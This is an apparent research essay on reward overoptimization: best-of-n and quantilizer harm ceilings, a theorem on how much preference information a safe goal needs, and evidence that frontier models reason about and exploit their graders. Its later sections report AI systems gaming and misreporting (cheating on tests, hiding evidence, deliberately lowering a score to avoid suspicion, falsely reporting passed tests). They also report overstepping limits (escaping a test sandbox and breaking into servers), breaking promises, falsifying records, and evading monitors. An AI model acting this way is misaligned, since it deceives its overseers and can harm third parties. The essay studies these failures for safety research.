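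The definition uses expected value, which is a weakness when the stakes are high. An agent with a 10% chance of reducing the value to zero, and no effect otherwise, is catastrophic to degree 0.1, the same as an agent certain to destroy a tenth of the value. If the first agent doubled the value the other 90% of the time, its expected value would be 14.0, and it wouldn't count as harmful at all. The choice of programming language also matters in principle, since somebody could invent a language whose shortest program describes the ideal city. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological, which seems fair.

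A researcher could measure harm from an overoptimization curve only if they knew where the baseline and orthogonal values lie on its vertical axis. A judge that only compares chat answers can't locate either one. The curves do show how strongly the developers selected, and for best-of-n that is enough to put an upper bound on the harm.

### A ceiling on harm from best-of-n

Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. It can select an answer only if the chatbot draws it, and the chance of drawing that answer at least once in n attempts is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one.

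The same limit follows from the exact formula that Beirami and colleagues give for best-of-n. Let F be the share of the starting chatbot's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and G the share that score strictly lower. The answer's original probability is F − G, and its probability under best-of-n is:

Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹)

The second bracket has n terms, none of them above 1, so the original probability grows at most n-fold.

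If harm is never negative, adding it up over all answers shows that expected harm also grows at most n-fold. This holds for any proxy, however bad, because the number of harmful answers users see can't exceed the number the chatbot drew.

Suppose one sampled answer in a billion would cause serious harm. With n = 60,000, the chance that best-of-n sampling picks a harmful answer is at most 60,000 in a billion, or 0.006%, per question. Over a million questions, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 0.001 with one sample per question to as many as 60. The number gets close to 60 only if the proxy ranks the harmful answers at the very top. If the proxy puts them at the 99.9th percentile, best-of-60,000 practically never picks them.

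The ceiling on how much best-of-n sampling can multiply any answer's probability rises roughly exponentially with KL, by a factor of about 2.7 per nat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences that includes KL. At the far end of the family is the logarithm of the largest multiple for any answer, which is at most log n. The KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is about one nat lower when n is large, so the ceiling is about 2.7 times e^KL.

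### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor built a similar ceiling into a design for AI agents she called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from a chosen top percentage. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor proved that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

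Taylor's motivating example is an agent that trades stocks to make money and whose goal doesn't include avoiding market crashes. If one human trading plan in a million would cause a crash, an agent that picks from the top 1% of human plans would cause a crash at most once in 10,000 tries. An agent that looks for the most profitable plan might cause one every time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked any of them, but a determined search for the best apple by a bad standard might leave only rotten ones to choose from.

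Quantilizing also gives the highest average proxy score possible under such a ceiling. If no action can become more than ten times as likely, developers maximize the average by making the highest-scoring actions ten times as likely and continuing down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one, which happens after exactly the top 10%.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, which is hard to answer for language models. To keep the probability of a harm below one in a million while picking from the top thousandth of answers, the starting model has to cause it less than once in a billion answers. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests with no failures.

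The ceiling also compounds when an agent makes many decisions in a row. An agent that picks the best of ten options at each of nine steps can make a particular sequence of actions a billion times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in the repeated games Taylor analysed, so the guarantee is weakest for agents that take long series of actions.

A quantilizer's limit on the probability of bad outcomes also applies to good ones. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related objection to weaker optimization in general. Restricting an agent's planning across the board would significantly reduce its performance, and the gain in safety probably wouldn't justify the loss. This objection is strongest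 for tasks nobody knows how to do, where developers most want a capable agent.

### Why reinforcement learning has no fixed ceiling

If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. At β = 0.05 this bound is about 485 million, and it grows without limit as the penalty weakens. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was initially.

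A KL budget limits harm, but much less tightly than best-of-n does at the same KL. The table is for a harm with an initial probability of one in a billion, and it assumes the proxy ranks the harmful answers above all others. The last column gives the highest probability of harm any policy could reach at that KL.

| KL (nats) | n in best-of-n | Chance of harm under best-of-n | Highest chance under any policy |
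|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.0000006% | 6% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.00004% | 27% |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.006% | 52% |
| 15 | 8.9 million | 0.9% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 73% | 97% |

A policy in the last column uses its whole KL budget to make the harmful answers more likely, while best-of-n makes all high-scoring answers more likely. Training might never find such a policy, but a KL budget alone doesn't rule it out, even at 1 nat.

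Harm also grows very differently in the two columns. In the last one, it rises by roughly five percentage points per nat from early on. Under best-of-n, it stays near zero for 15 nats and then rises sharply, although it grows by a steady factor per nat over most of the range.

Reinforcement learning can keep the n-fold ceiling if its reward depends only on an answer's rank. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) showed that best-of-n is the best policy for a particular reward under a KL penalty. When no two answers tie, that reward is the logarithm of the answer's rank, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the penalty's weight β is 1/(n−1). An answer ranked first then gets the highest possible reward, zero, however extreme its proxy score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes exploits less of a problem.

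However, their training method also shows how a ceiling can disappear over time. It trains a chatbot to imitate its own best-of-n answers, then starts again from the improved chatbot. Taking the best of n from a best-of-n chatbot is the same as taking the best of n² from the original. With n = 2, each round doubles the ceiling, so 30 rounds of perfect imitation would raise it to about a billion, even though no single round would look like strong optimization.

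### How many bits does a safe goal need?

Without a ceiling, safety depends on the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it safely.

One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy score improves while the grid moves closer to a catastrophic blackout. The developers could forbid both tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks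 to forbid them all in advance.

Their theorem covers "consequentialist" proxies, which reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For the average true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

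(1/a) × [V log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u))]

The uninformed term, u, is the average true reward when the agent maximizes a goal unrelated to human preferences, plus half the standard deviation. The attainability, a, describes how reliably the agent can bring about one exact outcome. For each outcome, a fully informed agent's best chance of achieving it is averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible, and a is the highest of these averages.

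With V = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the square bracket comes to 2.33 bits. Everything else depends on attainability:

| Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits (0.29 kilobytes) |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (0.29 gigabytes) |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

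At one in a million, the required information would take up less space than many photos on a phone. Collecting it through comparisons would still take a lot of them, since each choice between two answers gives at most one bit, but a large company could do it. At one in a trillion, a reward model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each couldn't meet the requirement, because the whole model holds only 14 gigabytes. The uninformed term matters far less. At one in a million, making u ten thousand times smaller raises the bracket only from 2.33 to 8.97 bits.

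A simplified version of their proof shows where the multiplier comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. An average true reward of 0.5 therefore requires the top-scoring outcome to be good in about half of the groups. Making it good in every group would take log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per group. Making it good in half of them takes 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

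Marklund and colleagues think the actual numbers are enormous. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. But a designer only needs to pick out some safe record, not specify a complete one. For that to take a terabyte per group in the formula, u would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, and they offer no evidence for a value that small.

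By their November paper, Marklund and colleagues had also come to see the kind of reference value behind u as problematic, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. The inequality doesn't depend on the label "catastrophic", but applying it to the real world requires a separate argument that such an agent would do very badly.

### Do similar outcomes have similar rewards?

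The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This assumption doesn't hold for real reward models. Suppose a chatbot receives one of a million equally likely prompts, and count each prompt together with its answer as an outcome. The chatbot can't choose the prompt, so attainability is one in a million, and the theorem requires 2.3 million bits. But Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on at most 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies improved answers to prompts that weren't in the training data. If rewards were independent, comparisons on some prompts would be useless for all the others.

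That evidence comes mostly from ordinary answers, though, and a very capable agent could reach outcomes stranger than any in these experiments.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to a simple kind of generalization. They sort outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching some outcome in the group.

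The number of bits required can change greatly depending on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable independently of one another. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. If the same obstacle blocks all of them, the group is no easier to reach than any one member, and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits.

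Marklund and colleagues argue for the second possibility, reasoning that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in a predictable environment. This seems doubtful for the power grid. Nobody could make a year match one exact record of weather, demand and sensor readings, but a competent operator can usually get through a year without a major blackout. But some years without a major blackout are worse than others, such as those in which the agent disabled the safety limits and got lucky, or cut off a hospital to protect the grid. The size of the requirement depends on how finely people's preferences divide up the outcomes, and the theorem provides no way to estimate that.

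A safe fallback would also make the requirement small. If people were equally happy with any future in which the agent switches itself off, and it could do so 90% of the time, the minimum would be 2.6 bits. The theorem doesn't prove that 2.6 bits would be enough, and an agent that switches itself off isn't useful. But the length of the full list of human preferences doesn't by itself make catastrophe unavoidable.

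Another assumption is that the set of attainable outcomes is unrelated to what people want. The November paper gives a reason to doubt this too. People evolved on Earth, so they like oxygen, and Earth has plenty of it. Keeping the air breathable is probably easier than replacing it, even for a very capable agent, so the attainable outcomes may include more good ones than they would by chance.

### Fixed goals and fully informed agents

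The theorem requires most of its bits because the designer fixes the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. If the agent in the example with a million groups instead found out which group was attainable and then asked a person about that group's outcomes one at a time, it would find a good one after about 100 yes-or-no questions on average, rather than needing 2.3 million bits in advance.

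Marklund and colleagues suggest that this kind of continual learning could reduce the risk. The agent could get feedback from the designer on what it does, ask when it is unsure, and learn about preferences from the environment. All of this relies on people being able to judge an outcome before it becomes irreversible. In the grid example, an operator who sees only the outage count and the test results would approve of the agent's changes.

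Developers can also avoid rewarding distant outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a method from Farquhar and colleagues (2025) that never trains the agent on outcomes beyond a short horizon. It uses people's approval of each step in place of the long-term result. In their experiments with language model agents, this avoided exploits that take several steps to set up, including one in a programming task. An agent trained this way has no incentive to loosen a safety limit now for a better outage count next year, unless its overseers approve of the change itself.

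The assumption about knowledge is harder to assess. The agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and chooses its policy without error. No real system is like that, and the theorem gives no level of capability at which the danger begins. Most current systems get limited training and then run with fixed weights, without explicitly maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system could still behave as if it were maximizing a proxy.

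### Goldilocks' law

Under the theorem's conditions, a capable enough agent with too little information about human preferences does catastrophically badly. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can do some good with the same amount of information, a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some positive level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without any information.

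The proof covers the point where the pressure λ first rises above zero. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. The proof assumes that the proxy is the true reward, scaled down by some factor, plus independent noise. The true reward then initially rises with λ at a rate equal to the scaling factor times the variance in true value among the starting policies.

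The law guarantees some improvement, but it may be too small to be useful. For example, if half the starting policies are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, their variance is 0.01. With a scaling factor of 0.1, the first unit of λ raises the average from 0.5 by only about 0.001. The law also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy with the wrong bias could lower true reward from the start, as some of the reward models in earlier experiments did.

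The law also doesn't describe how the score falls. A single catastrophic strategy could take over within a narrow range of λ, like the exploit in the two-strategy example. If the agent moved through thousands of strategies, each a little worse than the last, the decline could stretch over any range of λ. Both cases are compatible with a small gain at low pressure and a catastrophe at very high pressure.

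## Do the curves still apply when a model reasons about how it is graded?

The 2022 curves describe models that found their proxy's errors by accident. Gao and colleagues warned that stronger models might exploit a proxy deliberately, which could abruptly break the trends.

Some recent models reason about their graders, meaning the programs, reward models or people that score their output. In the best-studied case, a model's sensitivity to its grader grew during training, with no clear jump. But the same model behaved very differently depending on what it had learned about the grader, which a curve plotted only against optimization pressure can't show.

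### Looking for errors on purpose

Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's answers to a programming problem exploits a flaw in the tests. Best-of-n needs about 690,000 draws for an even chance of finding such an answer, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 12 nats. Now suppose a stronger chatbot reasons about how the tests work in one answer out of 1,000, and finds and exploits the flaw in half of those. Best-of-n then needs only about 1,400 draws, or 6 nats. A developer who had measured only the weaker chatbot would expect exploits to become likely at about 12 nats instead of 6. The old formula might still fit the stronger chatbot, but with different constants.

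Reasoning about the grader could also cause the abrupt change by removing the smoothing that comes from averaging over prompts. In the earlier example with many prompts, the average fell gradually because unrelated exploits took over at different pressures. A general skill at finding a grader's errors would work on many prompts at once, so the average could fall as steeply as the curve for a single prompt.

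The scores also become less trustworthy. Researchers need a judge to measure gold reward, and a model that adapts to the judge it expects can raise the gold score without serving the true goal. It can also deliberately lower its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

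### Frontier models that exploit their tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were exploiting their tests. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites that report as evidence that exploits have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved.

A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

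METR had wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. These two figures work like a gold score and a proxy score for the same model, and they differ by a factor of at least 23. METR trusted neither as a measure of ability. Because they cover only one model, they show the size of the gap but not how it changes with optimization pressure.

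OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour, and the cheating was fairly overt. METR took this as a good sign about the company's ability to detect catastrophic misalignment. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that Sol wrote about being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may recognize tests less often, or it may recognize them without mentioning it.

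A model that reasons about its grader can be wrong about it. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, Sol tried to work out what the test was for. According to Forkast, it was completely wrong in about 70% of those samples and so chose strategies that didn't suit the test.

Exploits can also do damage outside the test. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and broke into another company's private servers. A benchmark score would not distinguish such a break-in from a harmless shortcut.

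### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

A model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 made-up facts about what the grader rewards, which conflicted with what the developers want, and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

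One test used two copies of the same model, each trained on synthetic news articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used the compact form more often than the second, the grader's preference had influenced the model more than the users' preference.

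Several details of the design matter:

- The facts came from training documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.
- The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, so the model couldn't simply copy a described response.
- The preferences had to conflict. When documents covered only one authority, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

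The researchers first checked the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. This run trained capabilities without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each conflict.

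They also tested a more serious choice than coding style, between being honest and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

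| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Results were similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify records. For the late version, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high with one set of documents as with the other. For the early version, they were about twice as high.

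The two late copies had the same reinforcement learning and then the same kind of extra training, yet one was mostly honest and the other mostly wasn't. A curve of honesty against training steps would need two values at the same point, which is a problem for any overoptimization curve. If developers tested only the copy that had learned that graders reward honesty, the late version would look better than the early one, with broken promises down from 24% to 9%.

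### How gradual was the change?

On the coding-style tests, the grader's influence relative to each of the other authorities rose on average between the early and late versions. The balance among the other authorities stayed flat or changed much less, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to all the documents. The rise was large and nearly steady on two of the four main tests. It was smaller on the other two, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of authorities.

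This looks more like gradual growth than a jump, but four saved versions are too few to rule out a jump. A sudden change between two neighbouring versions would appear as one steep segment of the curve. The main result also averages 14 tests and three coding habits, which would smooth out jumps that happened at different times.

The honesty results come from only two versions, so they don't show how honesty changed between them. The change could have been gradual. If the log odds of breaking a promise had changed at a steady rate, the two rates would have been about 68% and 15% at the halfway point, and the gap between them would have widened from 16 percentage points to 53 and then 78.

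Internal measurements give some further evidence that reasoning about graders grows during training. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found separate internal representations in Claude Fable 5 for tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. This distinction strengthened over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, which suggests that it had been using this information.

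*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not replicate the effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their documents and training right, and they warn that a negative result in a new model could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that the method didn't work. Still, the evidence that the effect grows across training comes from a single run of one model, so the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

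### Why more varied training may favour the grader

The blog post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common.

Evolutionary biology has a formula for this kind of change. The Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies to language models, relates the spread of a trait to how closely it goes along with success. Suppose a share p of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn a points more than the rest. The covariance between the trait and reward is then:

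p(1 − p)a

This is about 0.01a when p is 1% and 0.25a when p is 50%. It is enough that answers with such reasoning score higher, even if the grader never sees the reasoning.

Geodesic's toy model of reinforcement learning, described earlier, shows why the variety of training environments matters. In that model, the training a rare strategy needs to become common is inversely proportional to its starting share. Suppose each environment has its own exploit, which starts in one answer out of 1,000. Each exploit needs about 500 units of training (steps times learning rate) in its own environment to become common. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which starts in one answer out of a million, needs about 500,000 units, but training in any environment counts towards them.

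| Number of environments | Training before local exploits are common | Training before the general strategy is common |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 500,000 |

With 100 environments, the model learns 100 separate exploits long before it learns the general strategy of reasoning about graders. With 10,000, it learns the general strategy first. It takes equally long to learn both at 1,000 environments, or at 10,000 if the general strategy is ten times rarer at the start. On a graph of the number of environments against how common the general strategy is at the start, with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly similar boundary in its own toy model, where more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

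There can be a threshold in the variety of training environments beyond which a model reasons about graders instead of learning narrow exploits. A developer could cross it by adding environments, even with the same grader and the same amount of compute.

In Geodesic's model, whether the strategy spreads suddenly during a run depends on how common it is at the start. A very rare strategy looks absent for nearly the whole run and then takes over quickly. A strategy that starts at 10% grows throughout the run, and several saved versions would show the increase. The early version of o3 already responded to its grader to some extent, which fits a gradual rise. A model whose starting version never thinks about graders could change much faster.

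### A signal that builds up before cheating

Within a single task, cheating can look sudden because the model works honestly for many turns and then tampers with a test. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for a signal that changes before the cheating starts. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, and used the difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story to measure how badly a task is going.

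They then gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass. In runs where the model cheated, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's internal activity over the ten turns before the cheating began. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The two groups diverged about five turns before the cheating began.

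No particular level of the signal triggered cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the signal reached the level at which other runs cheated. How much it rose within a run was more informative. When a cheating run was compared with a run without cheating, the signal rose more in the cheating run 77% of the time. Using the rise to detect cheating would therefore be useful but would still produce many false alarms.

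The researchers also changed the signal directly, on a task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time.

| Amount subtracted | Cheating rate | Odds of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 32 to 1 |
| 0.125 | 83% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 39% | 0.64 to 1 |
| 0.375 | 10% | 0.11 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0% | |

Each of the first three reductions divided the odds of cheating by roughly 6 to 8. The cheating rate dropped steeply in the middle, but the log odds fell in nearly a straight line, as in the earlier two-strategy example. The result at the largest dose is misleading because the model stopped cheating when it no longer detected test failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that its tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed.

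This pattern fits Wu and Tang's finding that models turn to exploits when honest attempts earn too little reward, but it doesn't hold for every model and task. In Gemma, another open model, the signal also rose before cheating on the impossible programming tasks, but on a business task it distinguished cheating runs only at the moment of cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, it didn't distinguish runs that cheated from those that failed honestly. Developers would have to test such a signal on each new model before relying on it.

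### A local habit or a general aim?

A model can exploit a test without any concept of its grader. It may have learned that a certain trick usually scores well, much as the traffic agent learned to stop on the ramp.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on small grid worlds presented as text. In one, a hazardous shortcut earned observed reward but lost points on a hidden safety score. All four models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. A model that was tracking its supervisor should have behaved better when watched. But the prompts didn't explain the supervisor or the rewards, so the models may not have understood that anyone was watching.

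Reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and hidden reward in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore. They argue that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before discovering a safer one. This explanation does not require the models to reason about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested the habit explanation more directly with two models that had learned to tamper with tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. Documents about a grader's taste in coding style influenced these models more than the original versions. The grader's average influence on one coding practice rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that tampered, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. If the models had learned only a habit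 of tampering with tests, the documents should have had little extra effect.

The documents never mentioned tampering, so the results are good evidence that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than a specific exploit. The evidence for Kimi is much weaker. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b began seeking reward faster and more explicitly than Kimi. Apparently, one model can learn something close to a habit from the same kind of exploit that gives another a general tendency to please its grader.

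Even if a model generally tends to satisfy its grader, it may do so only to avoid modification or to protect some other goal, and the experiments can't distinguish these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Better graders, instructions and training

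Changing the grader can make the reward much harder to exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward came from scoring each investigation separately, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit.

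Rosu and Wang also made half the training cases harmless, which kept false alarms rare. In their best setup, the auditor improved steadily over three passes through the data, with no sign of a turning point. Its quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

Clear instructions have a more limited effect. In a grid world where an agent is meant to race around a track, Çağatan and Zhao's prompts normally left out the goal. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of roughly 45. A related model with more extensive reasoning scored 48 without being told, so the first model's original failure was due partly to a lack of ability and partly to missing information.

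Developers can also penalize exploits that an automated monitor detects, but the monitor then becomes part of the proxy. Hu and colleagues point out that training may reinforce the exploits the monitor misses, so a monitor that works well early in training can fail to detect exploits later. A falling rate of detected exploits could therefore mean that the model has become more honest or better at avoiding detection.

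Their alternative lets the model learn from detected exploits, but confines what it learns from them to a set of parameters that the developers remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters prevented exploits, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors, so it's unknown whether it would work on a model that reasons about the monitor itself.

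In another approach, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. Using the exploit then no longer conflicts with what they asked for, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to defy them. Redwood Research thinks this can help motivations that lead to good behavior compete with reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy, since models trained this way can still behave badly in other situations.

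## Do the curves show that danger requires a threshold of agency?

The curves don't settle whether danger requires a threshold of agency. They show that optimizing against a bad proxy can lower true reward without any agency, but they contain almost no information about whether a catastrophe could happen without agency.

A system has agency to the extent that it pursues a goal by choosing actions for their expected effects on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building powerful AI without agency, divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. A threshold of agency would be a level below which a system couldn't cause a catastrophe, however bad its proxy was.

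### Needing agency and arriving suddenly

Danger could require agency and still grow gradually, or require none and arrive suddenly.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure in which no AI system needs to seek power. For example, police forces use machine learning to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and eventually they do this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice and fix the measure. When fixing it becomes too complicated for human reasoning, they automate that job too, using another easily measured target. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

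A sudden failure doesn't require power-seeking either. In the simulation where a car stopped on the highway ramp, true reward fell abruptly as the agents' networks grew, even though the car wasn't trying to control anything beyond the traffic.

Among systems that do seek power, the danger could grow gradually or jump suddenly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that loss of control will become more likely and more severe as developers devote more computing power to agentic AI. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to carry over to situations far outside its training but its good behaviour does not.

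A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence against a need for agency, and a sudden drop is weak evidence for one.

### The argument that risk grows smoothly

Later authors do use the 2022 curves in arguments about misaligned AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites them as the mechanism that turns aligned behaviour into misaligned behaviour as optimization pressure grows, while noting that the gold judge was a synthetic stand-in for people. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe the gap between proxy and true reward as growing in predictable ways. An argument from such findings to the conclusion that catastrophe needs no agency would have three premises:

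- Optimizing a bad proxy does harm even if nothing in the process has a goal.
- The harm changes smoothly as systems and optimization get stronger.
- A catastrophe is a larger amount of the same harm.

Best-of-n is good evidence that optimization can do harm without goals, because the program that picks the answer only compares numbers. But the chatbot that writes the answers learned from text by people, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a model that imitates people is imitating agents. The whole system may therefore have goals even though the selection step has none. This hardly matters for the 2022 models, whose worst answers don't look planned. A stronger chatbot might write some answers to pursue a goal, and best-of-n could then make those answers up to n times as likely.

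The evidence for smooth growth fits the argument less well. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves whose constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but larger proxies were harder to exploit, and the size of the policy made little difference. Anyone who extrapolated only those trends would predict that overoptimization gets milder as developers scale up. The evidence that more capable policies do more damage comes mainly from other experiments, including the traffic and epidemic simulations, where the damage appeared abruptly. No single experiment shows harm growing smoothly with capability until it becomes serious.

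The idea that catastrophe is more of the same harm has the least support. The heavily optimized summaries of Reddit posts were close to nonsense. Optimizing them further could make them completely useless, but a useless summary only wastes a few seconds of a reader's time. This kind of harm is limited, even though the formulas for gold reward allow the reward to fall indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence and that most known cases of reward hacking are benign. They give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. Similarly, a coding agent that took random actions on a power company's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. For catastrophe, whether optimization leaves a system capable matters more than how steeply the gold score falls. Optimization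 that makes outputs less coherent moves a system towards the robot's kind of failure, while a coding model that learns through optimization to tamper with tests stays fluent and capable as it does the wrong thing.

Christiano's slow-failure scenario supports the idea that ordinary proxy harm can add up to a disaster better than the curves do, because in it the proxies govern companies, police forces and legislatures. However, its systems manipulate and deceive people with great skill, so the scenario supports the possibility of catastrophe without power-seeking more than catastrophe without agency.

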